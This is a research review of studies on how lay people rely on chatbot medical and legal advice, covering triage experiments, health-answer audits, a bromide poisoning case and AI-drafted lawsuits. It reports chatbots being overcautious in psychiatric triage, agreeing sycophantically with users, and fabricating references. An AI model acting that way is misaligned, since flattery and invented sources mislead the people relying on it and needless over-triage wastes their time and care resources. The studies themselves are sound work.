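These experiments also suggest that people notice a chatbot's errors mainly on subjects they already know something about. In the first two experiments, the first conversations covered questions that students felt sure about, and the chatbot changed their minds 84% of the time when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. The last conversations covered questions they were unsure of, and the chatbot was no more persuasive when right than when wrong. Most people who ask a chatbot about a rash or an eviction notice do so because they know little about the subject.

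Feedback seems to improve people's judgement more than financial incentives do, though the tasks differ too much for a firm comparison. People who ask serious questions usually have a lot at stake and get poor feedback on the answers. A cold clears up whether or not the chatbot's advice was sound, and a tenant who loses a case may never learn that the chatbot misdescribed the law.

### Medical and legal advice

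Few experiments have tested how lay people react to wrong medical advice, and many of those measure what people think of the advice, not what they do with it. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (*People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, 2024) took 150 questions and doctors' replies from an online medical forum, had a language model answer the same questions, and asked four physicians to rate the model's answers. They then showed a selection of the replies to 300 lay people in three experiments. In the first, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI system had written each reply, and were right about half the time. Their confidence was close to 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

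When participants did not know the source, they rated the less accurate AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' replies, and said they were about as likely to follow them. Some details of the study make this result less alarming. Shekar and colleagues labeled an answer "low accuracy" if most of the physicians rated it "maybe" or worse, so the group includes doubtful answers as well as plainly wrong ones. The doctors' replies were also easy to match, because they were brief forum posts, some with spelling mistakes. The AI model is also old by current standards.

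*But it sounded confident*, a study of chatbot advice on medical decisions, suggests that people can notice when a chatbot is wrong. Participants rated their trust in inaccurate advice about two points lower than their trust in accurate advice. Neither age nor self-reported health literacy was significantly associated with trust. However, people may still accept advice they trust less.

Labelling the source of health advice seems to have little effect on how credible people find it. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* attributed the same kind of advice to a human nurse, an AI nurse or ChatGPT, and the label accounted for only about 3% of the variation in perceived credibility.

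Of these studies, *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) best measures the behaviour itself. In cases with a clear right answer, community health workers known as ASHAs followed 84.7% of the chatbot's correct answers and 58.7% of its incorrect ones. The 26-point gap is a fair measure of how much they noticed, because someone who noticed nothing would accept both kinds equally often. It is close to the 27 points in Jones's first conversations and twice the 13 points in Shaw and Nave's Study 1. When the chatbot presented itself as a friend, the gap nearly disappeared, and the workers trusted 90% of its incorrect advice. They had some training in health, so members of the public might do worse, though the public is less used to acting on instructions about patients.

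Lay people seem to prefer a chatbot's legal advice to a lawyer's, even though they can often recognise it. In *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) showed people in Britain advice on traffic, planning and property disputes, some from a lawyer and some from a language model. Participants who did not know the source were more willing to act on the model's advice, and a second experiment found the same. In a third, participants told the two sources apart more often than chance, unlike Shekar's participants.

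This preference does not show over-reliance, because a layperson may reasonably prefer clearer advice, and the model's advice may have been correct. Schneiders and colleagues compared advice by source, not by whether it was right or wrong. They asked people how willing they would be to act on it, but did not observe what people did when a deposit or court deadline was at stake.

A small pilot on computer security, *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025), gives some idea of how people judge a chatbot's advice. One participant said that trust was "shattered" after bad navigation advice and then bad password advice, and rejected all later advice. Another, who had received good advice first and knew little about antivirus software, followed wrong advice about it and was pleased to get "a straight answer". Some participants followed the chatbot's advice despite their doubts,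 so noticing a mistake does not always prevent over-reliance.

### What makes people check

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) studied who checks a chatbot's answers. They asked 199 people six factual questions, showed them a chatbot's answer to each, and tracked which web pages they opened. The chatbot was wrong half the time. Some participants got a neutral version, while others got a warm one that used emojis and greeted each query with "Amazing question!"

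Whether people checked a chatbot's answer depended mostly on the person. There were 82 people who consulted a source other than AI on all six questions and 63 who never did. People who trusted chatbots more checked less, and people checked more when they thought a question was hard for a chatbot. Whether the answer was wrong made no detectable difference to whether they checked it, which suggests that they couldn't reliably sense when something was off.

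After adjusting for other factors, warmth roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with a chatbot's wrong answer, but it did not change how often they checked. The share who got the question right did not fall significantly, perhaps because many who rejected the chatbot's answer picked another wrong option.

Consulting ordinary websites did not significantly improve accuracy either, although consulting another AI source did. The website result is weak evidence against searching the web, because Yazan and colleagues deliberately chose questions for which search results were misleading. The correct maximum dose of a common painkiller should be far easier to find.

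In this experiment, links supplied by the chatbot made up only 1% of the non-AI pages that people opened, although citations should make checking even easier. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when people do read the sources. They gave 46 physicians 16 dermatology questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with passages from textbooks and guidelines. They judged whether each passage supported the answer, and then answered again.

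The system raised physicians' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%, leading them to correct 110 wrong answers and abandon 23 correct ones. Both effects depended on whether a cited passage seemed to support the system's answer, which a passage on the right disease could do without settling the question. When the system was right and the physician had been wrong, physicians adopted its answer in 77% of cases if at least one passage seemed to support it, and in 34% if none did. When the system was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their own answer in 35% of cases with apparent support for the system's answer, and in 92% without it.

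The drop from 92% to 35% is based on only 48 decisions, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign good and bad citations at random. The physicians rated the passages after seeing the system's answer, so those who already found the answer convincing may have rated the passages more generously. The link between citations and deference may therefore be weaker than it appears. The results also may not apply to the public, because physicians can often tell when a passage is irrelevant, whereas a patient may notice only that the answer cites a reputable source. Patients who never open a source can still be misled by its presence, though not by its contents.

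Warnings are easier to provide, but there is little evidence here that they help people catch errors. In their first two experiments, Jones and colleagues told all participants that the adviser "may not always be correct" and asked them to think critically. Among students who got no feedback, 89% still accepted the chatbot's answer to a question they were unsure about, after it had been wrong four times in a row. Every student saw the warning, so its effect can't be measured. It may have helped a little, but it clearly wasn't enough. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) tests ways of communicating risk alongside health answers. It measures people's trust in chatbots, their trust in chatbots relative to a search engine, and their confidence in deciding when to rely on chatbots, but a warning could change all three without helping anyone spot a wrong answer.

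A chatbot that expresses doubt about a particular answer should be more useful than a general notice, provided it does so when the answer is likely to be wrong. Yazan and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Kim and others that varied expressions of doubt in answers to medical questions. Participants could also search the web, which reduced blind agreement and improved accuracy, but people with AI were still less accurate overall than people without it. Shaw and Nave also recommend uncertainty indicators but did not test any.

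Making people wait before they accept an answer might also help. In Shaw and Nave's Study 2, half of the participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. They followed wrong advice about as often as people with unlimited time (72.3% and 74.6%), but those who rejected it seldom had time to work out the correct answer. When the advice was wrong, the time-limited group solved only 6.2% of puzzles correctly, about 12 percentage points fewer than the group with unlimited time. This doesn't prove that an enforced pause would help. Yazan and colleagues made everyone wait ten seconds before moving on, and many people still accepted wrong answers, but the experiment had no group without the wait, so it can't show whether the pause made a difference.

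Dolan reports that Shaw advises people to form an answer first and then use AI to challenge it. The physicians in Chanda's study formed an answer first, but still gave up about a third of their correct answers when the system was wrong. A layperson with an unfamiliar symptom may have no first answer, and a delay meant to encourage reflection could be dangerous for someone with signs of a stroke.

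## Does chatbot health advice help or harm the people who use it?

Nobody has yet shown that people who ask chatbots about their health end up healthier or sicker than people who don't. In the best experiment so far, lay people using a chatbot chose the right level of care about as often as people using their ordinary sources, but were worse at naming what might be wrong. When chatbots are tested without human users, some results are better and some are alarming, depending heavily on how the testers ask for the answer. A few trials show benefits, mainly when the chatbot interviews the user or when the user has medical training.

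### The Oxford experiment

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether chatbots help lay people decide what to do about symptoms. The team, based mainly at the University of Oxford, used ten written case descriptions. Three doctors drafted the cases and revised them until all three agreed on the right level of care for each, from five options: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the agreed answers, listed the conditions each patient might have. In one case, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema, caused by a bleed around the brain (a subarachnoid haemorrhage).

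Between August and October 2024, the researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the web). The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or a trusted website, usually the NHS site. Each participant worked through up to two cases, choosing a level of care and naming the conditions behind the choice. The researchers collected 600 responses from each group.

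Given the full text of a case, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which implies that it did so in a little under half of its answers. It was also better at naming the more dangerous "red flag" conditions. The differences between the control group and the chatbot groups in choosing the level of care were small enough that they could be due to chance.

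For safety, the level of care matters more than the name of the condition, because patients don't need a diagnosis to go to the emergency department. By that measure, the chatbots did no detectable harm or good, though a success rate of about 43% left a lot of room for improvement. People in all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the cases were. Participants who used GPT-4o were still more likely than the control group to say they would recommend chatbots to friends and family for medical purposes, so high user satisfaction in polls is weak evidence that the advice helped.

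The participants were also paid £2.25 to act as patients. Real patients may describe their pain better because they can feel it, or worse because they are frightened.

All three models date from 2024, and developers have since released much stronger ones. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests, but consider it unclear whether the people using them would also do better. A repeat of the experiment would also need a different control group, because many people who look up a symptom the usual way now read an AI summary in their search results, which few people saw in 2024.

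### Where the information was lost

The models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when given the full case, but in only 66% to 73% of their conversations with people. People then left many of those correct suggestions out of their final answers.

To find out why, the researchers read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and case. In 16 of them, the person's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the person mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. One participant with the gallstones case did not tell the chatbot where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which a doctor would have asked about.

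The models also made mistakes. Two of them responded to an incidental term in the user's message ("Saudi Arabia" in one conversation, "pre-eclampsia" in another) instead of the symptoms. Another recommended both a partial US phone number and the Australian emergency line in the same conversation, although the participants lived in the UK.

Two participants given the brain-bleed case told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The model advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other, who also mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly, to seek emergency care. Sudden onset is a classic sign of a bleed, so the model may have been reacting to that detail, although Bean and colleagues treat the two answers as an extreme example of inconsistency. The first answer was still dangerous, because a severe headache with a stiff neck needs urgent attention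 however it began. The participant who received it had no way of knowing how much the missing detail mattered.

The second loss happened when people chose among the chatbot's suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants' final answers listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, so people did only slightly better than if they had picked at random. Some judged by tone, and one explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another seems to have held back symptoms to test the chatbot's suggestions against them later.

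Much of this was under-reliance. When a chatbot mentioned a relevant condition, people left it out of their final answer roughly half the time or more. Many people also over-relied on the chatbot by adopting one of its wrong suggestions. The experiment can't show how common each problem was, because participants did not record their own views before consulting the chatbot. A few used the chatbot well. One participant assigned the kidney-stone case corrected a model that had misread the symptoms, and reached the right answer.

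Ordinary tests of medical knowledge did not predict how well people did with the chatbots. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 exam questions on the same conditions, and on some topics a model scored over 80% while fewer than 20% of the people using it answered correctly. When a language model played the patient in place of the participants, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, far more often than real people did, and it did poorly on different cases. Most other studies of chatbot health advice involve no human users, so their results, good or bad, may be poor guides to what happens in practice.

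### Chatbots that interview the user

If people leave out symptoms because they don't know which ones matter, a chatbot might do better by asking. Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google in *SymptomAI*, with people who had real symptoms. Between June 2025 and April 2026, 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app described their symptoms to one of five chatbots, assigned at random. One, Gemini 2.0 Flash with hardly any instructions, let the user lead the conversation. The other four drew out more information, either by asking the questions that medical schools teach or by choosing their own.

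Some participants had also received a diagnosis from a health professional, and the researchers checked whether it was among the chatbot's five suggestions. The four interviewing chatbots were on average 27.6% more accurate than the user-led one. Those that asked standard medical questions were right 77.5% of the time, and those that chose their own questions were right 72.1% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance.

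The researchers also asked clinicians to read 517 of the conversations and list possible diagnoses. Other clinicians then compared three lists for each case, two from clinicians and one from the chatbot, without knowing which was which. They ranked the chatbot's list best more than half the time, compared with the third expected by chance. This is a strong result for the chatbot, but it does not show that using one is better than visiting a doctor, because the clinicians could not examine the patients or ask them questions.

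The trial had no group without AI, and it measured the chatbot's accuracy but not what people did afterwards. An interview can reduce the first problem that Bean and colleagues found, which is that the chatbot never receives the important facts. The second problem might remain, because a user who receives five possible diagnoses still has to choose among them.

Most consumer chatbots let the user lead the conversation, which can go badly when the first message sounds harmless. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, tested four such cases in July 2026 on three models chosen to resemble ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. One patient opens with "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning" and only later mentions having diabetes and skipping an insulin injection. Those facts point to diabetic ketoacidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that can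 kill if untreated. In their first replies, all three models gave home-care advice and a list of warning signs, but none asked about long-term illness or regular medication.

Across the four cases, the models gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions in 9 of 12 runs. A short instruction to ask about urgency first reduced that to zero. Even then, only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about long-term illness or medication at the start. Early advice is not always bad, and without the instruction the models still corrected a patient's dangerous plan, such as sleeping it off, in 8 of 9 runs once the patient had mentioned it. The risk is that a sick person is reassured by the early advice and ends the conversation before answering any questions.

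A larger test suggests the habit is widespread. *CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) scored 11 models at 269 points in conversations where the patient reveals information in stages. Even when told to be brief, safe and focused on action, the models limited themselves to asking for more information in only 33.5% of the situations that called for it. They often recommended care too soon instead. GPT-5.5 drafted the cases and classified the replies, and the human reviewers were a doctoral student in public health and a medical trainee, so experienced doctors might dispute some of the labels.

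### ChatGPT Health and the missed emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. In February, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York published in *Nature Medicine* the first independent test of its safety. They wrote 60 scenarios across 21 medical specialties, and three physicians agreed on how urgent each one was, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). The researchers then collected 960 answers by testing 16 versions of each scenario, which varied details such as the patient's race or gender, whether the patient had insurance, and whether someone was playing down the symptoms.

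ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies, advising less urgent care than the case required. It handled textbook emergencies such as strokes and severe allergic reactions well, but in one asthma case it identified early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation and still advised waiting. *CARE-BENCH*, by Hua and colleagues, reports that it also recommended needlessly urgent care in 64.8% of cases that patients could have managed at home.

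The researchers also found that the message directing suicidal users to a crisis line appeared more reliably in lower-risk cases than when the user described a specific plan for self-harm.

The 52% figure comes from only four of the 60 vignettes. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined the Mount Sinai team's released data in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* and found that immediate emergency care was the single acceptable answer in only those four. The four covered two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, each described once with measurements and once with symptoms alone. Each vignette had 16 versions, and ChatGPT Health under-triaged in 33 of the resulting 64 answers.

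ChatGPT Health under-triaged asthma in 28 of 32 answers (88%) but ketoacidosis in only 5 of 32 (16%). Because these rates differ so much, their average is a poor guide to how it would handle heart attacks or sepsis. The asthma standard is also open to dispute. The patient could still speak in full sentences after four doses from an inhaler, and a physician who worked on the reply did not think the emergency department was the only defensible answer. That is one doctor's opinion, whereas three doctors set the standard for the original study.

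Fraile Navarro and colleagues also questioned the format of the Mount Sinai prompts, which required the chatbot to choose a letter from A to D even if it would normally ask a question first. For their reply, they tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the basic version of all 60 vignettes in four ways, changing the wording of the case, the form of the answer, or both.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Acceptable answers, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergencies |
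|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with the original instructions | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| As a patient might write it | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| As a patient might write it | Letter | 84.4% | 21% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but under-triage of the four emergencies ranged from 17% to 50%. The free-text failures were mild, since the AI judges classed the advice in every one as "see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours". A typical reply to the ketoacidosis patient without measurements was to check glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. The judges had instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore any conditions, so they counted this reply as a failure, although a patient who followed it exactly would probably reach a hospital in time.

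The answer format does not always affect chatbot advice in the same way. In an earlier experiment with their own asthma case, Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in all 25 attempts when it could write freely, but in none of 25 when it had to answer with a letter.

The reply overturns the claim that AI chatbots miss half of all emergencies, because four vignettes about two conditions can't support a general rate, even for ChatGPT Health. But it does not show that ChatGPT Health is safe. The team had no access to the product and tested models through programming interfaces, so the Mount Sinai answers are still a record of what the product did. The six models also did badly on the asthma case without measurements, however the researchers asked the question, recommending the emergency department in at most 4 of 12 answers.

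The reply also doesn't address the crisis-line fault or another Mount Sinai result, which deserves more attention than the 52%. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* reports that when family or friends in the vignette played down the symptoms, ChatGPT Health's recommendations changed significantly in borderline cases, mostly towards less urgent care (odds ratio 11.7, with a wide margin of error from 3.7 to 36.6). This matters because real patients often have a relative who plays down their symptoms.

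The defence of conditional advice also depends on patients reading all of it and following it. "Go to hospital if your ketones are high" is good advice for someone who owns a ketone meter and can use it. The Oxford participants dropped about half of the correct suggestions they received, so some real patients would presumably miss the condition attached to the advice too. Neither the Mount Sinai team nor its critics tested this.

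Sumant Ranji, a physician who directs a centre for diagnostic research at the University of California, San Francisco, considered both the Oxford and Mount Sinai studies in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* and concluded that patients should not use publicly available language models for diagnosis or triage. This seems too strong, because people with chatbots in the Oxford experiment were no worse at choosing the level of care than people without them, and the 52% figure is weak evidence. The Mount Sinai researchers gave narrower advice. They said people should seek medical care directly for symptoms such as chest pain or shortness of breath and not rely solely on a chatbot. They did not suggest giving up AI health tools altogether.

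### Psychiatric emergencies and excess caution

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) found far less under-triage in psychiatric cases, but a great deal of over-triage. It used 112 vignettes covering problems such as suicidality, psychosis and eating disorders, at four levels of urgency. The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergency cases, or 5.5% (with a margin of error from 1.8% to 15.9%), each time advising an assessment within 24 to 48 hours instead of immediately. In their explanations, they often noted that the person was deteriorating badly, but treated the absence of suicidal intent or violence as a reason to wait.

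In 763 of their 786 errors, the chatbots advised care that was too urgent. They did worst on cases that needed an assessment within a week, getting only 19.6% right. The answers used to score them are less reliable than they look, because the clinicians who rated the vignettes agreed only 63% of the time. Counting as emergencies only the vignettes on which at least three quarters of clinicians agreed raised the under-triage rate to 8.1%.

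The test conditions favoured the chatbots. The messages had a median length of 564 words and contained every relevant fact, unlike what most people write in a crisis. The chatbots' instructions also described the task as psychiatric triage. The 5.5% rate is therefore probably lower than the rate in ordinary use, which nobody has measured.

Excess caution is the safer error for any one patient, but it has drawbacks. *CARE-BENCH* cites evidence that crowding in emergency departments delays treatment for other patients, and that clinicians who receive too many low-value alerts start to ignore them. People may likewise start to ignore a chatbot that sends them to hospital with every headache. The Oxford participants showed no clear sign of over-caution, as their estimates of urgency were not significantly higher with a chatbot than without one. Chatbots that are too cautious in tests may not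 make real users too cautious, since users can ignore the advice.

### How often are other health answers wrong?

Nicholas Tiller, of Harbor-UCLA Medical Center, and colleagues audited chatbots' answers to general health questions in a paper published in *BMJ Open* in April 2026. Patient Safety Learning's *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation* (2026) reports that in February 2025 Tiller's team put 50 questions to each of five chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek). Experts rated 30% of the 250 answers somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic. A problematic answer was one that could plausibly lead a lay reader who followed it without professional guidance to ineffective treatment or harm.

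The one-in-five figure does not measure how often chatbots mislead ordinary users, because the researchers chose subjects that attract misinformation, including stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, and wrote questions intended to push the chatbots towards bad answers. They acknowledge that this may have overstated the problem, according to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*. Open-ended questions produced 40 of the roughly 49 highly problematic answers, which is worrying because such questions are closer to the way people normally ask. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer, where bad advice can be fatal.

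Chatbots do somewhat better on questions like those patients really ask. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* summarises an audit of four older chatbots by Draelos and colleagues. In that audit, 21.6% to 43.2% of answers were problematic, depending on the chatbot, and 5% to 13% were unsafe.

Newer chatbots seem to do even better, though the evidence comes from narrow subjects. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* covers 11 questions about an injury to the cartilage and ligaments of the wrist. Of 44 answers, 8 contained something inaccurate or misleading, and none met the definition of potentially harmful advice. The eight came from Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash, while ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity had none. Bad advice about a wrist injury is less likely to do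 serious harm than bad advice about cancer treatment or insulin.

Citations have improved less. None of the five chatbots in Tiller's study produced a fully accurate list of references. In the rosacea comparison, ChatGPT-5.2 fabricated between 18.2% and 50.0% of its references. Users who check such an answer may find that a source doesn't exist, which is a useful warning about the answer's reliability.

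None of these audits measured harm. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* makes this point about an experiment in which evaluators judged that only 31% of ChatGPT-4's 94 answers to incomplete self-diagnosis questions were correct. The result shows that the answers could mislead people, but the researchers did not count misdiagnoses or delayed treatments among real patients.

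### The man who replaced salt with bromide

In the best-documented case of physical harm after a chatbot consultation, a 60-year-old American poisoned himself with sodium bromide. His doctors describe the case in *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025). He had no history of mental or physical illness when he came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day of admission he was hearing and seeing things that weren't there. He tried to escape, and the hospital placed him under an involuntary psychiatric hold.

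Once treatment began to work, the patient could explain what he had done. He had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and found only advice about cutting down on sodium. Having studied nutrition at college, he decided to experiment on himself by removing chloride instead. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months.

Doctors once prescribed bromide as a sedative, and it was a common cause of psychiatric illness in the early 20th century. The man's blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range. Standard laboratory equipment reads large amounts of bromide as chloride, so his first results showed an excess of chloride, which he had given up. He spent three weeks in hospital, recovered, and was still well without medication two weeks after he left.

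The doctors never saw the conversation, so what ChatGPT told him is unknown. They inferred only from the dates that he had used version 3.5 or 4.0. He recalled reading that bromide could replace chloride, but the doctors thought this probably referred to other uses, such as cleaning. The answer may have been correct if he asked a general question about chemistry, in which case his mistake was applying it to food. If he said he wanted something to put on his dinner, the answer was dangerously wrong and he relied on it too much.

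The doctors themselves asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride. The reply included bromide and mentioned that context mattered, but it contained no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. They presume that a medical professional would have asked. Their test makes the man's account plausible, but it can't show what the chatbot told him, since its answers may vary each time and depend on what the user has already written. It is also unclear whether he would have found bromide through a search engine. He was already on an extremely restrictive diet and distilling his own water, so he may have been unusually willing to try bromide.

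Equally striking anecdotes suggest that chatbots can help. Bean and colleagues cite a 2023 news report of a child with chronic pain whose condition ChatGPT identified after 17 doctors had failed to.

### Evidence of benefit

Chatbots can make patients feel better prepared to see a doctor. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) analysed conversations with 802 American adults who wanted to prepare for an appointment. Participants used either a plain chatbot or one designed to guide them step by step, by asking about their health, explaining what was likely to happen and helping them draw up questions. Both ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Among participants who answered a survey afterwards, 73.8% of those who used the guided chatbot felt prepared, compared with 57.0% of those who used the plain one, and 81.4% felt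 confident about what to ask, compared with 67.1%.

Clinicians who reviewed a sample of the conversations rated both chatbots highly for medical safety and found the structured one more thorough. This is a sensible use of the technology, because a doctor sees the patient soon afterwards. But Google ran the trial on its own product and excluded people who were pregnant or had known mental health disorders. The trial compared only two chatbots, so it doesn't show that either is better than making notes by hand. Participants' ratings also did not correlate significantly with the clinicians', so the people who felt best prepared may not have received the best preparation.

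Medical students showed the largest benefit in comparisons with people who had no AI. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, researchers randomly assigned 68 students to diagnose cases with or without a language model. Students with the model diagnosed correctly 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without it. In one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with the model made the correct diagnosis, and none of the others did.

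The Oxford participants also had capable models, yet were worse at naming conditions than people without a model. The two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure why. The students faced rare diseases that most of them couldn't have named unaided, whereas the Oxford cases were mostly common complaints that people can look up on the NHS website. Students also know which symptoms to report and can recognise a diagnosis that doesn't fit. People without this knowledge have the most to learn from a chatbot, but may also find it hardest to give it the right facts or pick out the right answer.

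## What happens when people take legal problems to a chatbot?

Chatbots help people without lawyers understand letters, draft complaints and start lawsuits, but no large study has shown that they help people win. Courts have good records of chatbots inventing cases, because judges and opposing lawyers look up citations, but almost nobody records bad advice that never reaches a courtroom.

### What people ask

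About one in six people in the UK with a recent legal dispute have asked a chatbot about it, according to JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*. JUSTICE, a legal reform charity, and the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, surveyed 3,287 people through an online panel between December 2025 and January 2026. Of the 1,428 who had had a legal dispute in the past two years, 233 (16.3%) had used a chatbot for help with it. The share was 26% among people aged 18 to 24 and 10% among those aged 55 to 64, although legal problems were about equally common at every age. An online panel leaves out people who are rarely online, so the true share is probably lower.

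Seventy-seven of the users shared their conversations. They most often asked directly about their rights regarding faulty goods, tenancy deposits, evictions or unfair dismissal. Many wanted help with writing. One user, who had been contacted by a bailiff about council tax on a former home, asked for a script to read on the phone. Others used the chatbot to check on their own lawyers. One participant pasted in an email from a solicitor and asked the chatbot to put it in "normal person language".

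Many also wanted comfort. They were frightened of a hearing or of losing a job, and one felt "lost and powerless". The researchers worry that people who seek emotional support and legal help in the same conversation may get less reliable advice, because training a chatbot to be friendly seems to make it more likely to err and to reinforce false beliefs. This fits what Yazan and colleagues found about warm chatbots. One JUSTICE participant described a possible medical negligence claim and asked whether the chatbot agreed, a question that invites sycophancy. The researchers have not yet assessed the replies, so their worry is still a reasonable guess.

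Only 6% of these people, about 14, relied on a chatbot alone. The average user drew on 3.7 sources of help, compared with 1.9 for everyone else. Chatbot users were less likely than others to have consulted a solicitor (33.9% compared with 44.6%) but somewhat more likely to have gone to Citizens Advice or a legal helpline. The survey can't show whether chatbots replaced solicitors or whether people turned to chatbots because they couldn't afford a solicitor.

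### More lawsuits without lawyers

A US federal lawsuit begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff sets out the facts, the law and the remedy sought. Writing one is hard for a layperson, but a chatbot can draft one in minutes. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, looked for the effects in records of more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' lawsuits. For about two decades, roughly 11% of cases involved a self-represented litigant. The share reached 14.5% in the 2024 fiscal year and 16.8% in 2025. The number of such cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year up to 2022 to 41,490 in 2025, while the number of cases in which lawyers represented the parties hardly changed.

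Nearly all of the growth came from people bringing cases rather than defending them. It was strongest in fields such as civil rights, consumer credit and foreclosure, where much of the work is telling a clear story in writing. There was almost no growth in patent and securities cases, which need sustained expertise.

The results of these cases barely changed. Among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, judges dismissed about 60% before ChatGPT and 63% afterwards, and the share that settled went from about 20% to 23%. Outright wins stayed below 1%. But because there were many more cases, settlements within 180 days rose from roughly 390 a quarter to over 900, and dismissals from roughly 1,200 to over 2,500. Nobody knows what the settlements were worth or how many of these plaintiffs would not otherwise have sued.

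The courts also have more to read. By the second quarter of 2025, a self-represented case had 23.3 docket entries (such as filings and orders) in its first 180 days, up from 16.9. The figure for cases with lawyers also rose, from 18.2 to 22.5.

A second study, Cohen-Sasson's *The New Pro Se*, examined 12,842 complaints about civil rights and certain federal statutes filed by people representing themselves. It flagged complaints as showing signs of AI if they combined unusually even sentence lengths, a varied vocabulary and words that chatbots favour. Among recent complaints that did not use a standard court form, the flagged ones had a median of 6.01 legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.40 for the rest. But judges dismissed 61.1% of the flagged cases that had ended, compared with 53.6% of the others. Plaintiffs won 6.4% of the flagged cases that reached a clear judgment and 8.4%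 of the others, but the difference means very little because the flagged group had only three wins in 47 cases.

More citations did not bring more wins. People with weak claims that no lawyer would take may be the ones who turn to chatbots, so the result doesn't prove that AI made the complaints worse. In Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Cohen-Sasson suggests that AI has removed two filters. Drafting used to be hard enough to deter people, and a lawyer might have told them their case was weak, whereas a chatbot tends to agree with them. On this account, many of the new plaintiffs relied too much on a chatbot's encouragement, though neither study had access to their conversations.

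Some good claims may also fail because of how people use AI. James Tyminski, a defence lawyer, told Law360 Pulse about a plaintiff who filed five or six very long amended complaints, which he thought AI had helped to write. The court struck out most of them and then dismissed her case. Tyminski believed she would have recovered something with a lawyer, and as opposing counsel he had no obvious reason to overstate the strength of her claim.

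### Did AI cause the increase?

Shah and Levy tested for AI-written text with Pangram, a commercial detector. They drew 200 complaints at random from each year between 2019 and 2026, removed the standard header and flagged any document that Pangram gave a nonzero probability of being AI-generated. They flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022. The rate then rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18.0% in early 2026.

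One false alarm in 800 is an error rate of about 0.1%, and even a rate several times higher would account for little of the 18%. But the check covers only people who wrote before chatbots were common, and perhaps few of them were laypeople, since lawyers, journalists and researchers supply much of the archive. The detector may also miss reworded AI text. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* cites a test in which paraphrasing cut detection from 70.3% to 4.6%, and notes that the benchmark Shah and Levy relied on contained no legal text.

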